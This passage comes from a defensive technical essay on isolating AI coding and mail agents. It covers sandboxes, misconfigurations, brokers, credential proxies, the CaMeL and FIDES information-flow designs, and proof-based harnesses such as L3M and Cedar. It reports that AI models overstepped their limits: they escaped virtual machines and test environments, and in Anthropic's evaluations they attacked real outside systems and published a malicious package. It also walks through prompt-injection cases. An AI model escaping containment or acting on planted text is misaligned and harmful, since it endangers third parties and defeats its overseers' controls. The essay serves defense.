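The best way to shrink the exposed part is to provide fewer devices. Amazon Science reports that QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code in 2020, compared with Firecracker's 50,000 lines of Rust. Amazon built Firecracker to run customers' short programs in its cloud, so it left out the BIOS, USB, displays, speakers and microphones. According to AWS, Firecracker also doesn't support graphics, direct access to physical hardware or most older devices. Firecracker's monitor runs without special privileges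 and can make only 36 system calls, some with restricted arguments, so a flaw in a virtual device doesn't immediately give an attacker control of the host. Firecracker now offers optional features, such as memory that an operator can add while the machine is running, but each is worth enabling only if the agent needs it.

gVisor's introduction calls virtual machines the "gold standard of workload isolation", but its *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer by itself. Recent evidence supports the warning. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, reports for the security company Trail of Bits that a model with advanced hacking skills escaped a QEMU virtual machine three times, including after a full update of the host's Linux distribution. One computer is a small sample, and QEMU has much more device code than Firecracker.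 Even so, nobody should now treat an ordinary virtual machine as certain containment for a model with those skills.

### Programs that read the agent's files

A coding agent's sandbox has to include the project folder, because the agent's job is to edit it, even though diagrams of sandboxes usually show the user's files outside. Programs outside the sandbox read the same folder.

Suppose the sandbox in the example works perfectly and the tests can't reach the keys. The agent changes the project's build file, which the sandbox allows. Later, the developer builds the project from an ordinary terminal, and the build tool runs the commands in that file with the developer's full permissions, so those commands can read the keys. The rule has failed even though the sandbox, the kernel and the build tool all worked as intended.

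Many project files can start programs in this way.

| Host program | Files it may act on | Safer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Editor and its extensions | Project settings and task definitions | Ignore agent-made changes until a person approves them |
| Version control | Repository settings and hooks | Make them read-only for the agent |
| Build and test tools | Build files and source code | Run the tools inside the agent's sandbox |
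| Package installer | Dependency lists and installation scripts | Install inside the sandbox, with pinned versions |
| The harness | Its own settings, hooks and extensions | Keep them outside the folders the agent can write to |

In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, written for Pillar Security, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report finding seven boundary failures across four coding agents. Nearly all involved trusted components outside the sandbox that acted on something the agent had written.

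Each host program that acts on the agent's files is part of the trusted computing base for the rule about the keys, including editor extensions that a developer may have installed years before using an agent. These programs were reasonably safe when only colleagues wrote the project's files. A hijacked model can now write the same files, so the programs should treat them as untrusted input.

Some harnesses already protect the most sensitive files. Mintlify's documentation for Codex lists the `.git` and `.codex` folders as always read-only, even when the agent can write to the rest of the project. An ordinary Git commit writes to `.git`, so commits must happen outside the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring approval when an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program on the host. They also recommend recording which files came from the agent, the user and the original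 repository, so that a reviewer could concentrate on the agent's changes.

A list of sensitive files can't solve the whole problem, because the project's source code is also a set of instructions. If the developer runs the finished program outside the sandbox, it has the developer's permissions, whichever file the agent edited. The general fix is to run everything the agent has changed inside the sandbox until somebody has reviewed it.

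Exemptions from a sandbox can create the same weakness. Claude Code's users can list commands to run outside its sandbox, usually because a tool doesn't work inside it. Anthropic's documentation warns that if an exempt tool takes instructions from a file in the project, the agent can write that file and then run the tool with the user's full access. Often the tool will work inside the sandbox if it is given access to one more folder or network address.

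### When the settings are wrong

A sandbox enforces the boundary its settings describe, so a wrong setting can defeat it without any flaw in the code. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, is off by default, while Codex applies its sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode. When a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, it covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools, hooks or local tool servers. If the sandbox can't start because a package is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has set the program to exit instead. Claude Code may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox unless the user turns these retries off, and a saved permission can approve the retry without a prompt.

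A wrong setting can have serious consequences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Anthropic's models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied them. When the models couldn't reach their intended targets, or found what looked like another route, they attacked real systems. One model published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 outside computers.

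The models used a connection that somebody had left open, so they didn't need to defeat any isolation software. By contrast, in an incident OpenAI had disclosed earlier in July, its models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. The sentence about internet access in Anthropic's prompts described a boundary but didn't enforce it.

The open connection didn't stop the tests from running, which helps explain why it lasted so long. Anthropic found three incidents in July after reviewing 141,006 runs. It found a fourth in August that dated from January, so the problem had existed for about six months before anyone noticed. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions either.

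Anthropic at first considered the incidents mainly an operational failure. It revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), concluding that the models had also dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. It still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Better behavior by the models could have prevented the harm, but the security failure was in the configuration, because a secure test can't depend on the model behaving well, especially when its purpose is to find out what an unreleased model will do.

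Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, "the configuration of the environment itself". Automated checks of recent internal tests of unreleased models found no case of a model breaking through Anthropic's sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find that models had used several misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. At least in these tests, misconfiguration was a more common problem than broken isolation code.

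Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, permit no outside connection except to the model's own service, and keep the keys for that service outside the environment. A user can run a similar check on a laptop by having the agent try to write a harmless file outside its permitted folder and contact a blocked address. The agent has to make these attempts itself. In Claude Code, a command the user types directly usually runs outside the sandbox, so it may succeed even when the sandbox is working.

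### Choosing enough isolation

The right amount of isolation depends on the model's skills and on what an escape would expose. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), describes using different boundaries for different products: gVisor for the claude.ai website, Seatbelt or bubblewrap for Claude Code on a user's computer, and a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork. Anthropic also notes that credentials kept out of a sandbox can't be stolen from it. For an everyday coding agent, deny-by-default process rules and a project folder without secrets may be a sensible minimum.

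Fast patching helps with every boundary, because each relies on a host kernel and most add software of their own. The operator has to update the kernel, the container software or virtual machine monitor, and the libraries they use. Installing a Linux distribution's updates may not be enough, since a fix can take time to reach its packages. If the operator removes an unused device or service, they no longer have to wait for fixes to it.

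For a model that can find new flaws by itself, a separate physical machine is a better choice than a virtual machine on a developer's laptop, because the agent then shares no kernel, memory or virtual devices with the computer that holds the keys. The firewall between the two machines and the accounts that administer the agent's machine must still be trusted, so neither machine should accept the other's requests without checking them. The separation also ends when the developer copies the finished project back to the laptop. If the developer builds it there without a review or a sandbox, the agent's code runs on the same computer as the keys.

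## Moving most of the harness out of the trusted part

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach, but the harness that issues those commands often keeps the user's full authority. Privilege separation addresses this by splitting a program so that only a small part holds dangerous authority. The rest can contain mistakes, or even hostile code, without breaking the policy.

OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, is the standard precedent. A login server needs enough authority to start a session as any user, and it also has to parse whatever strangers send it. When one process did both jobs, a parsing bug could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Niels Provos and two colleagues described the fix in 2003. An unprivileged process handles the network traffic, while a small monitor holds the authority and accepts only a short list of requests, such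 as checking a password. An attacker who takes over the network process can make those requests but can't otherwise use the monitor's authority.

### A broker for the mail agent

The same split works for the small office's mail agent. The agent loop, context handling, plugins and most tools are on the untrusted side with the model. A separate process, the broker, holds the mail password and accepts only requests to send a given text to a given address. It parses each request strictly, checks the recipient against the address book and sends the message itself.

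In the original design, enforcing the mail rule depended on trusting the harness's tool-call parser. With a broker, the parser no longer has to be trusted for this rule, because the broker parses the request itself and acts only on the result.

The operating system still has to prevent the untrusted side from accessing the broker's memory and files or the address book. If a person approves messages, the broker also has to display them. Otherwise, the harness's interface has to be trusted again.

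If the split works, a fault anywhere in a million-line harness gives an attacker no more power over the mailbox than control of the model would. The conversation is less safe, because an attacker who compromises the harness can see every email the agent has read. The untrusted side therefore needs restricted network access too.

### The harness outside the sandbox

Developers have argued since early 2026 about whether the harness should run inside or outside the sandbox, according to Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* (2026), a vendor's article that favors running it outside. By July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and Amp had released platforms that run the loop outside the sandbox.

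Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test and push the change to the company's code host. Luzzardi's *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox* describes a layout that would handle the task as follows.

1. The harness runs on the company's server and sends the conversation to the model, using the model provider's key.
2. The model requests a test run. The harness checks the call and sends the command into the sandbox.
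3. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output. It contains the project's files but no credentials.
4. When the model asks to push the change, the harness uses a token that it keeps on the server.

If the model's commands run in a sandbox and the keys stay outside it, the commands are no longer in the trusted part, but the harness still is. A hostile test can read everything in the sandbox without finding a key. But the harness runs outside the sandbox, where the keys are. Every package the harness loads can read them, and a mistake in how it handles the sandbox's output could expose them.

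Luzzardi's company, Mendral, runs one agent for dozens of engineers and stores the agent's memories and skills in a shared database. The harness makes them look like files. It sends requests for project files to the sandbox and requests for memories to the database. Shell commands bypass this routing, and Luzzardi admits that Mendral's two guards against them, a prompt instruction and a command parser, can fail. A command that gets past them should cause more confusion than harm, because the memory folders don't exist inside the sandbox and the database credentials stay on the server.

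### The harness inside an external runtime

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* takes the opposite approach with OpenShell, a program that creates a restricted environment and controls what leaves it.

1. An orchestrator asks OpenShell to create a runtime and apply a policy.
2. The harness starts inside the runtime, along with its plugins and tool servers.
3. The model requests a test run, and the harness runs the tests in the same runtime.
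4. When the harness tries to push the change, OpenShell checks the request against the policy before it can take effect outside.

Sub-agents get their own runtimes, with limits they cannot exceed. OpenShell has to be in place before the harness starts, because the harness could skip it if it were an optional tool.

NVIDIA argues that a harness is a poor place for a security guarantee because developers design it to be easy to change. In DeepSeek's harness, for example, plugins can replace core behaviors, possibly including the checks. The argument is sound, though NVIDIA makes OpenShell and stands to benefit from it.

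In this layout, a harness bug can allow any action the policy permits, and a policy is hard to write at the runtime's level. The runtime can easily block a connection to an unknown computer, but it would have to interpret the code host's protocol to allow a push to a draft branch and refuse one to the released version. NVIDIA recommends checking high-impact actions in the system that performs them, which here is the code host.

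| Layout | Trusted for actions outside the sandbox | Where secrets sit | What a harness bug permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one container | The harness and every program beside it | In the container | Theft of the keys and any use of them |
| Harness outside | The harness, its packages and the sandbox | On the server, with the harness | Theft of the keys and any use of them |
| Harness inside an external runtime | The runtime, its policy and the host | In the runtime's protected part | Anything the policy allows |
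| Harness outside, keys in a vault | The vault, its proxy and the sandbox | In the vault | Anything the proxy allows |

Anthropic moved from the first layout to the last. Its *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company's hosted agents originally ran in the same container as their credentials, so an injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker with those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrower tokens, but decided that relying on them meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with limited access. Instead, it moved the harness out of the container and kept service credentials out of reach of both. The change also cut the median wait for a first response by about 60%, because the model could start without waiting for a container.

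### Credential proxies

A credential proxy adds a key to a request after the request leaves the sandbox. Posting the agent's comment on an issue at the code host takes five steps.

1. The harness sends the request with no key, or with a placeholder.
2. The sandbox's network rules allow it to reach only the proxy.
3. The proxy identifies the session and checks that it may use this service.
4. The proxy fetches the key from a vault, adds it and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
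5. The proxy returns the reply, which should not contain the key.

Anthropic uses a proxy of this kind for MCP tools. Each request carries a session token, which the proxy uses to look up the real credentials. For Git, Anthropic's set-up code instead uses the repository's token to copy the project into the sandbox and configures the connection so that later pushes work. This protects the token only if the configuration keeps it out of files that sandboxed code can read.

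Malware like the code in the compromised LiteLLM releases would find no provider key in a harness that keeps the key in a separate proxy, but it could still send requests through the proxy while it was running. A hijacked model can do the same, so a proxy that checks only the destination lets the model perform every operation the key permits. If the key allows deleting projects, the model can delete them without reading the key.

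To allow comments but not deletions, the proxy has to parse each request, and a forbidden request could get past the check if the service parses it differently. A key with fewer permissions is often simpler. The proxy also handles the agent's traffic in plain text, so it is trusted with the contents as well as the key. The proxy should refuse connections from outside the sandbox, because otherwise an attacker could use a stolen session token from there.

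### Requests that look harmless

A broker that checks one request at a time can miss where the data came from. In their description of AGATE, the gate for existing harnesses, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a maintenance guide that tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a public record for an internet domain. The agent is allowed to read files and update such records, but the value is the server's secret key, and whoever controls the domain can read it.

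AGATE looks for this by comparing outgoing text with fragments of text it has already recorded. In tests, an attack that rewrote a parameter got past the comparison, while 6 of 11 harmless file-processing tasks triggered refusals. Progent's rules check an argument's value but have no record of where it came from. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, label each value with its origin and carry the label through every step, so rewording the text doesn't remove it.

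### CaMeL's two models and interpreter

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, builds on a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work, while a quarantined model reads untrusted material but has no tools. The privileged model never receives the quarantined model's output and can only refer to it by name, for example to have it displayed.

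Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits the CaMeL paper with finding a flaw in this pattern. Suppose the privileged model plans to send a file to an email address that the quarantined model extracts from a document. Text in the document can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the file goes to the wrong person even though the plan is intact.

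CaMeL fixes this by having the privileged model write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value depends on. It also tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their tags.

Suppose the user of the mail agent asks it to find the accountant's address in Ben's last email and send the March invoice there. The privileged model might write:

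```
message = last_email(sender="Ben")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the accountant's address", message, EmailAddress)
invoice = read_file("invoices/march.pdf")
send(to=address, attachment=invoice)
```

1. The interpreter fetches the email and tags `message` with its source and the people who may read it.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and has to return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter gives `address` the tags of `message`, because one came from the other.
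3. The interpreter reads the invoice and tags it as readable by the office's staff and the accountant.
4. The policy for `send` checks that the recipient came from the user or is in the address book, and that the recipient may read the attachment. If either check fails, the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user.

Suppose an attacker has planted text in Ben's email. The text can't add a step or select another file, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the email. It can make the quarantined model return a stranger's correctly formatted address, but the policy then stops the message. A genuine new address for the accountant would also fail the check, so the user would have to approve it. But if the planted text names another known contact who is allowed to read the invoice, the message goes to the wrong person without breaking the policy.

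*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows in a formal model that an ordinary agent can't use this policy. Once the agent's language model has read the email, every later argument may depend on the email, so the check always fails.

The separation also changes who has to be trusted with secrets. Willison notes that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that runs the privileged model then receives the request but not the user's emails.

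### Tests of CaMeL

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. For *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and CaMeL completed 49, or about half. Another 22 failed under both CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it because the plan did not accomplish the task, and both systems blocked 17 more. The researchers expect a stronger planning model to do better, so the lower figure doesn't mean that CaMeL has become less useful.

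In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether CaMeL still works when several agents cooperate. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialized agents under an orchestrator and ran 949 attack cases for each model and configuration. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
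| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When every agent used CaMeL, all the attacks that still worked crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants on the messaging service Slack. The orchestrator put the summary, including text planted in a database, into its message to a notification agent. Although each agent followed CaMeL's rules, the notification agent's privileged model treated the whole message as the user's request and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

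Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' fix, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output and keeps the tags on data that passes between agents. The interpreter is therefore also trusted to enforce the boundary between agents.

The researchers set no data policies, so the results test the separation of plans from data but not the check on recipients. The benchmark also contains a fixed set of attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so its results don't show how much CaMeL helps.

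### FIDES and its labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps the usual agent loop and adds two labels to each piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read it.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label. Anything derived from an untrusted value is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

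{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

FIDES can enforce two basic policies. The first allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it and its arguments are trusted, although a policy can exempt some arguments, such as the text of a message. The second allows an action that sends data only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

Once a simple agent with these labels reads one stranger's email, its whole conversation is untrusted, and it can no longer take any action that needs a trusted decision. FIDES avoids this by storing the untrusted parts of a tool's result in variables and showing the planning model only their names. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool, have a quarantined model process it, or inspect it and accept the untrusted label.

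In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar.

1. The agent reads the emails into a hidden variable.
2. The quarantined model answers whether there is a meeting request, and can return only yes or no.
3. The planner inspects that answer.
4. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
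5. The planner creates the event from that variable without reading it.

A yes-or-no answer is still untrusted, but it carries only one bit of information and can hardly contain an instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it. The attacker still influences whether an event appears and what it contains. Repeated questions also add up, since 20 answers allow about a million combinations, and a policy that judges each answer separately would not limit the total information.

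Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent, and the hidden variables made the agent more useful while the checks were on. The table gives completion rates for ordinary tasks without attacks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
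|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Averaged over the four areas, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the basic agent under the same checks, but about 34 points lower than that of the unprotected agent. With OpenAI's o1, its lead over the basic agent grew to 16 points. The researchers left out the restriction to answers such as yes or no, which they found unnecessary for most of these tasks, so the evaluation does not test it.

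The researchers labeled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. In a real deployment, an administrator would have to label the data without knowing the attacks in advance. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often an administrator would get them right.

### What remains trusted

| Component | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Trusted | Trusted |
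| Planning model | Trusted, and never reads tool results | Trusted until it inspects untrusted data |
| Quarantined model | Untrusted | Untrusted when it reads untrusted data |
| Enforcement code | Interpreter and policy functions | Agent loop, variable store and policy check |
| Labels and tool annotations | Trusted | Trusted |
| Tools | Trusted | Trusted |

Both designs trust the planning model, so they do not fully adopt the hijacked-model assumption. They try to keep the attacker's text away from the planner, whereas *L3M* assumes that the injection succeeds. The difference matters if the planner makes a mistake or hostile text reaches it another way. Nikolaou and colleagues' version of CaMeL's tracking treats constants in the program as trusted. A hijacked planner could therefore write a stranger's address directly into the `send` line, and a rule that accepts any trusted address would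 allow it. A rule that compares every recipient with the address book would still block it.

The user's request can contain hostile text too. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL treats the first prompt as harmless, although an attacker may have tricked the user into entering it. They suggest screening prompts, but a filter can miss attacks. A better interface would let the user attach outside text as untrusted data.

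The annotations can amount to a lot of trusted configuration. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 policies for functions that change something in CaMeL's set-up for AgentDojo, plus rules for labeling the output of 46 other functions. Many labels depend on the situation. For example, a calendar event's description may be trustworthy if the user wrote it but not if a guest did. FIDES's evaluation inferred an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely.

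In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up to FIDES, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let the user endorse untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains ten chores, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. The trusted computing base then includes the user's reading of the email, because any instruction the user overlooks has the same authority as the ten chores.

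Even a correct interpreter can leak information through the order or number of its actions. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that reads a secret number and contacts a website that many times. No request contains the secret, but the website's owner can learn it by counting the requests. They recommend limiting such loops and using a smaller planning language that would be easier to analyze than Python. FIDES also blocks only explicit flows of data, because blocking every indirect flow would forbid too many useful actions.

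### Tasks that don't fit

In CaMeL, tool results can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but they cannot add new ones. The privileged model therefore can't write a suitable program for a request to do whatever Ben's email asks, because it can't read the email. FIDES can inspect the email, but then needs endorsement or approval for actions with consequences. This requirement caused many of AgentDojo's banking tasks to fail in FIDES, because they ask the agent to follow instructions in a file.

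The privileged model also has to write code to handle tool results it has not seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output before CaMeL could complete a reasonable number of tasks. If a tool returns unpredictable text, the quarantined model would first have to put it into a fixed form.

CaMeL checks its policies against one call at a time, which makes some rules about a whole run awkward to express. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues describe a rule that an agent must eventually resolve or escalate every security ticket it opens. An agent breaks this rule by leaving out a call, so no check on a single call can detect the violation. They wrote seven rules for security work and an unsafe plan for each. Their extension of CaMeL, which examines the whole program before it runs, caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. They chose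 the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows a gap in CaMeL's policies but not how often the gap matters.

Neither design guarantees that an answer is true. An email can make the quarantined model produce a false or empty summary, and the agent will deliver that summary to the right person. A policy could require trusted text, but it would then block summaries of any email from outside.

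Christodorescu and colleagues observe that both designs assume tools with clear meanings. A policy can check the recipient of `send`, but the text of a shell command does not show what the command will do. CaMeL's interpreter could record that a command's text came from the user and label all of its output untrusted, but it could not track what the command did while it ran. A coding agent that works mainly through a shell would therefore get little protection from CaMeL or FIDES unless its developers replaced common commands with specific tools. The sandbox and the broker have to enforce the rules for the remaining commands.

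## Proving the remaining trusted code correct

A broker or an interpreter can take most of a harness out of the trusted part, but the remaining trusted code must still be correct. Anderson took "small enough" to mean small enough to be proved correct. Developers can now attempt such proofs with a proof assistant like Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). A person or an AI model writes a precise claim and a proof of it, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows.

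### What a proof can say about the mail broker

For the small office's broker, the main claim might be:

*For every address book B, request r and address a: if the broker sends mail to a after receiving r, then a is in B.*

Tests try some requests. A proof covers all of them, including malformed ones that no tester would think of.

A broker that never sends anything satisfies the claim, and so does one that attaches the wrong file to every message. To rule these out, the developer has to state and prove further properties, for example that the broker sends each approved message once and unchanged.

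The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the broker correctly and that the operating system keeps other processes out of the broker's memory. The theorem takes the contents of the address book as given, no matter who edited them.

A proof can also be about a different program from the one that runs. *PerMIT*, the design that protects an agent's long-term memory, comes with Lean proofs about a small interpreter that models the system for a single user. The paper states that the proofs apply to this model and do not show that a deployed harness matches it.

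### L3M's trusted base

Researchers at Amazon avoided much of that problem by writing a whole harness, L3M, in Lean. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so a theorem can be about the same function that the harness executes. Their paper, *L3M*, dated September 2026, lists what they trust:

- the Lean kernel, which checks the proofs, and the Lean compiler, which produces the running program
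- six small C files that make the system calls
- the Linux kernel
- four programs that the harness runs: `git`, `tmux`, `unshare` and `timeout`
- a fixed set of certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of web servers
- the model provider's API
- the settings and the ledger of grants in the shared Git repository where L3M keeps its agents' state
- the person who writes the first grant and answers approval requests

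The model is untrusted, along with tool results, the contents of repositories and plugins.

Six C files are easy to review, but the Linux kernel and Git are large programs. Proofs about L3M's own checks don't show that the kernel or Git is correct. The model provider has to be trusted mainly with secrets, because L3M already assumes an attacker chooses the tool calls.

### One network request

Suppose an agent needs to read documentation at `docs.example.org` and has no reason to contact any other server. An attacker has hijacked the model and wants it to fetch a URL on the attacker's server with stolen text hidden in it.

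1. A person writes a grant that allows network access to `docs.example.org` only.
2. When the agent starts, the harness creates one capability token for each kind of authority in the grant. The network token carries the list of permitted hosts. An agent without network access gets no network token.
3. The harness compares the tokens with the operations each tool uses, and offers the model only the tools that the tokens cover. Without a network token, the model would have no web-fetching tool to call.
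4. The model calls the tool with the attacker's address. The tool compares the host with the list in the token and refuses before making any request.
5. For a permitted host, the tool passes the token and the address to a provider, the part of L3M that contacts the operating system. The provider checks the host again and then sends the request.

The model can't supply a token of its own, because a tool call is text and a token is a value inside the running program. A badly written tool is a bigger danger, since it runs inside the harness. Slightly simplified, the relevant Lean code looks like this:

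```
structure NetCap where
  private mk ::
  floor : TrustFloor

fetch : NetCap -> HttpRequest -> Result
```

`NetCap` is the token and `floor` holds the permitted hosts. The word `private` means only the module that defines the token can create one. The last line makes the token a required argument of every fetch, so a tool without a token can't construct the request.

A programmer might try to bypass this, for example by opening a connection directly. Each build of L3M therefore runs an additional check, called a linter, and fails if the linter finds a violation. Only a short, named list of modules may access the operating system. Outside that list, the linter rejects any code that writes a file, starts a process or reads an environment variable. It also rejects a token created outside its own module, whether directly, through a default value or through code in another language. The linter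 examines the program after Lean has expanded all abbreviations, so renaming a forbidden function doesn't hide it.

The developers enforce this rule but haven't proved that the code follows it. The linter does not establish that code outside the named modules has no side effects, so a gap in the linter's checks could let a forged token through without contradicting any theorem.

### What the theorems cover

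L3M's main guarantees are seven theorems, or small groups of theorems, about checks in the running code.

| What the developers proved | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path that climbs out of the agent's folders | Links inside those folders, which the harness checks when it opens a file |
| A new agent's grant never exceeds its parent's, and no agent can grant authority to itself | Later grants by a person |
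| Start-up creates a token only for authority that the grant confers | Forged tokens, which the build has to refuse |
| Agents cannot spend more model calls than their parent had to lend | Loans and returns after the first batch |
| A program that the agent writes for itself uses only approved operations | Operations it reaches indirectly |
| With default settings, every call that cannot be undone and that no token limits goes to review | Whether the reviewer decides well |
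| Undo restores a file's earlier contents | Git's storage, and anything that has already left the computer |

The spending rule is the simplest to write down. If a parent agent has a limit of *L* model calls, lends *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on to its children, and keeps *k* for itself, then

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *k* ≤ *L*.

If a parent has 100 calls and lends 30 and 50, it can therefore keep at most 20. The theorem covers one successful round of lending. To extend it to a whole run, the developers would have to show that every later loan and return preserves the inequality.

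The file rule's guarantee depends on the exact wording of its theorem. The theorem covers only the text of a path, so it rules out paths that go up to a parent folder but not links inside the permitted folder that point outside it. Separate code refuses to follow links when it opens the file.

L3M makes such dependencies easy to find. When a theorem depends on an assumption about the outside world, such as Git returning the same bytes it stored, the developers write that assumption into the theorem's statement. A program then analyzes each proof to determine whether it depends on the kernel alone, on running compiled code or on a named assumption. This is better than the trust statements of most of the designs described earlier, because a reviewer doesn't have to rely on the developers' description.

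### Where L3M's proofs stop

Each theorem covers a single check, and none covers a whole session. The developers argue, but do not prove, that the checks work together. Every theorem about the host check would still be true if some part of the harness sent a request without calling that check.

The providers are the most important gap. A theorem specifies which addresses the host check accepts, but the provider has to perform the check and then contact the same host. If its network code interpreted an address differently from the check (a parser differential), the request could go to a different host. The same applies to the provider that opens files.

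Loading new code is another weak point, because Lean can execute parts of a source file while compiling it. L3M restricts what an agent's own programs may contain, but there is no proof that a malicious source file can't affect the computer while L3M loads it.

L3M also has a shell without a sandbox, for agents whose grant includes a permission called `wild`. The confinement argument does not apply to this shell. An agent using it could edit its own grant, and by default only a review of each command could prevent this. Granting `wild` therefore leaves the user with the same protection as an ordinary coding agent with approval prompts. Users have an incentive to grant it, since L3M solved fewer benchmark tasks than Claude Code did.

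Even without that shell, an agent can do harm with the permissions it has been granted. If it is allowed to read a secret key and push to a public repository, it can publish the key, and no theorem rules that out.

According to *L3M*, *The LLMbda Calculus* proves one strong property about how information flows through an agent, for a complete but small language, and runs the verified interpreter as the harness. *L3M* proves weaker statements about a system with real files, Git and network access. An operator who needs secrecy would prefer the information-flow theorem, but would have to fit the agent's work into the smaller language.

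### Cedar's two engines

L3M's approach requires a harness written in Lean, whereas most harnesses are in TypeScript, Python or Rust. Cedar connects a proof to ordinary code in a different way. It is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for rules about who may do what. The office's mail rule could look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"office",
  action == Action::"send_email",
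  resource
) when { resource.addressBook.contains(context.recipient) };
```

Cedar refuses a request unless a `permit` rule matches it, and any matching `forbid` rule overrides the permission. The order of the rules makes no difference.

Cedar's developers wrote the engine twice, as a short model in Lean and as the fast Rust version that customers use. They proved properties of the Lean model, such as that a matching `forbid` rule always wins. They then compared the two versions through differential testing, the method that exposed the disagreements between JSON parsers. A program generates random policies and requests, gives each to both versions and reports any disagreement. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that the team found 4 bugs while writing the proofs and another 21 through testing.

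Random tests can miss a rare case where the Rust engine and the Lean model give different results, so users can be less certain about the engine than about the model. But the developers can write fast, conventional code and change it without redoing every proof.

AI agents have since applied the same method to a much larger program. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote functions from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, in Lean. The agents tested each rewritten function against the real interpreter on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent had to accept the result. They have covered 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython, and the work has led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of those bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Every harness written in Python depends on this interpreter,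 so a proof about the harness's source code would have assumed that those bugs didn't exist.

Cedar suits agents because its engine doesn't use a language model. Amazon's AgentCore service can check agents' tool calls against Cedar rules at a gateway, and the payment rules discussed earlier were also for Cedar. But the engine bases its decision on the request it receives, so the harness has to fill in `context.recipient` from the tool call, and the mail tool has to use the same recipient. The code that builds the request and acts on the decision therefore remains trusted. The policy does too. In the payment example, a verified engine would have allowed the late-night payment because the rules allowed it.

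### The falling cost of proof

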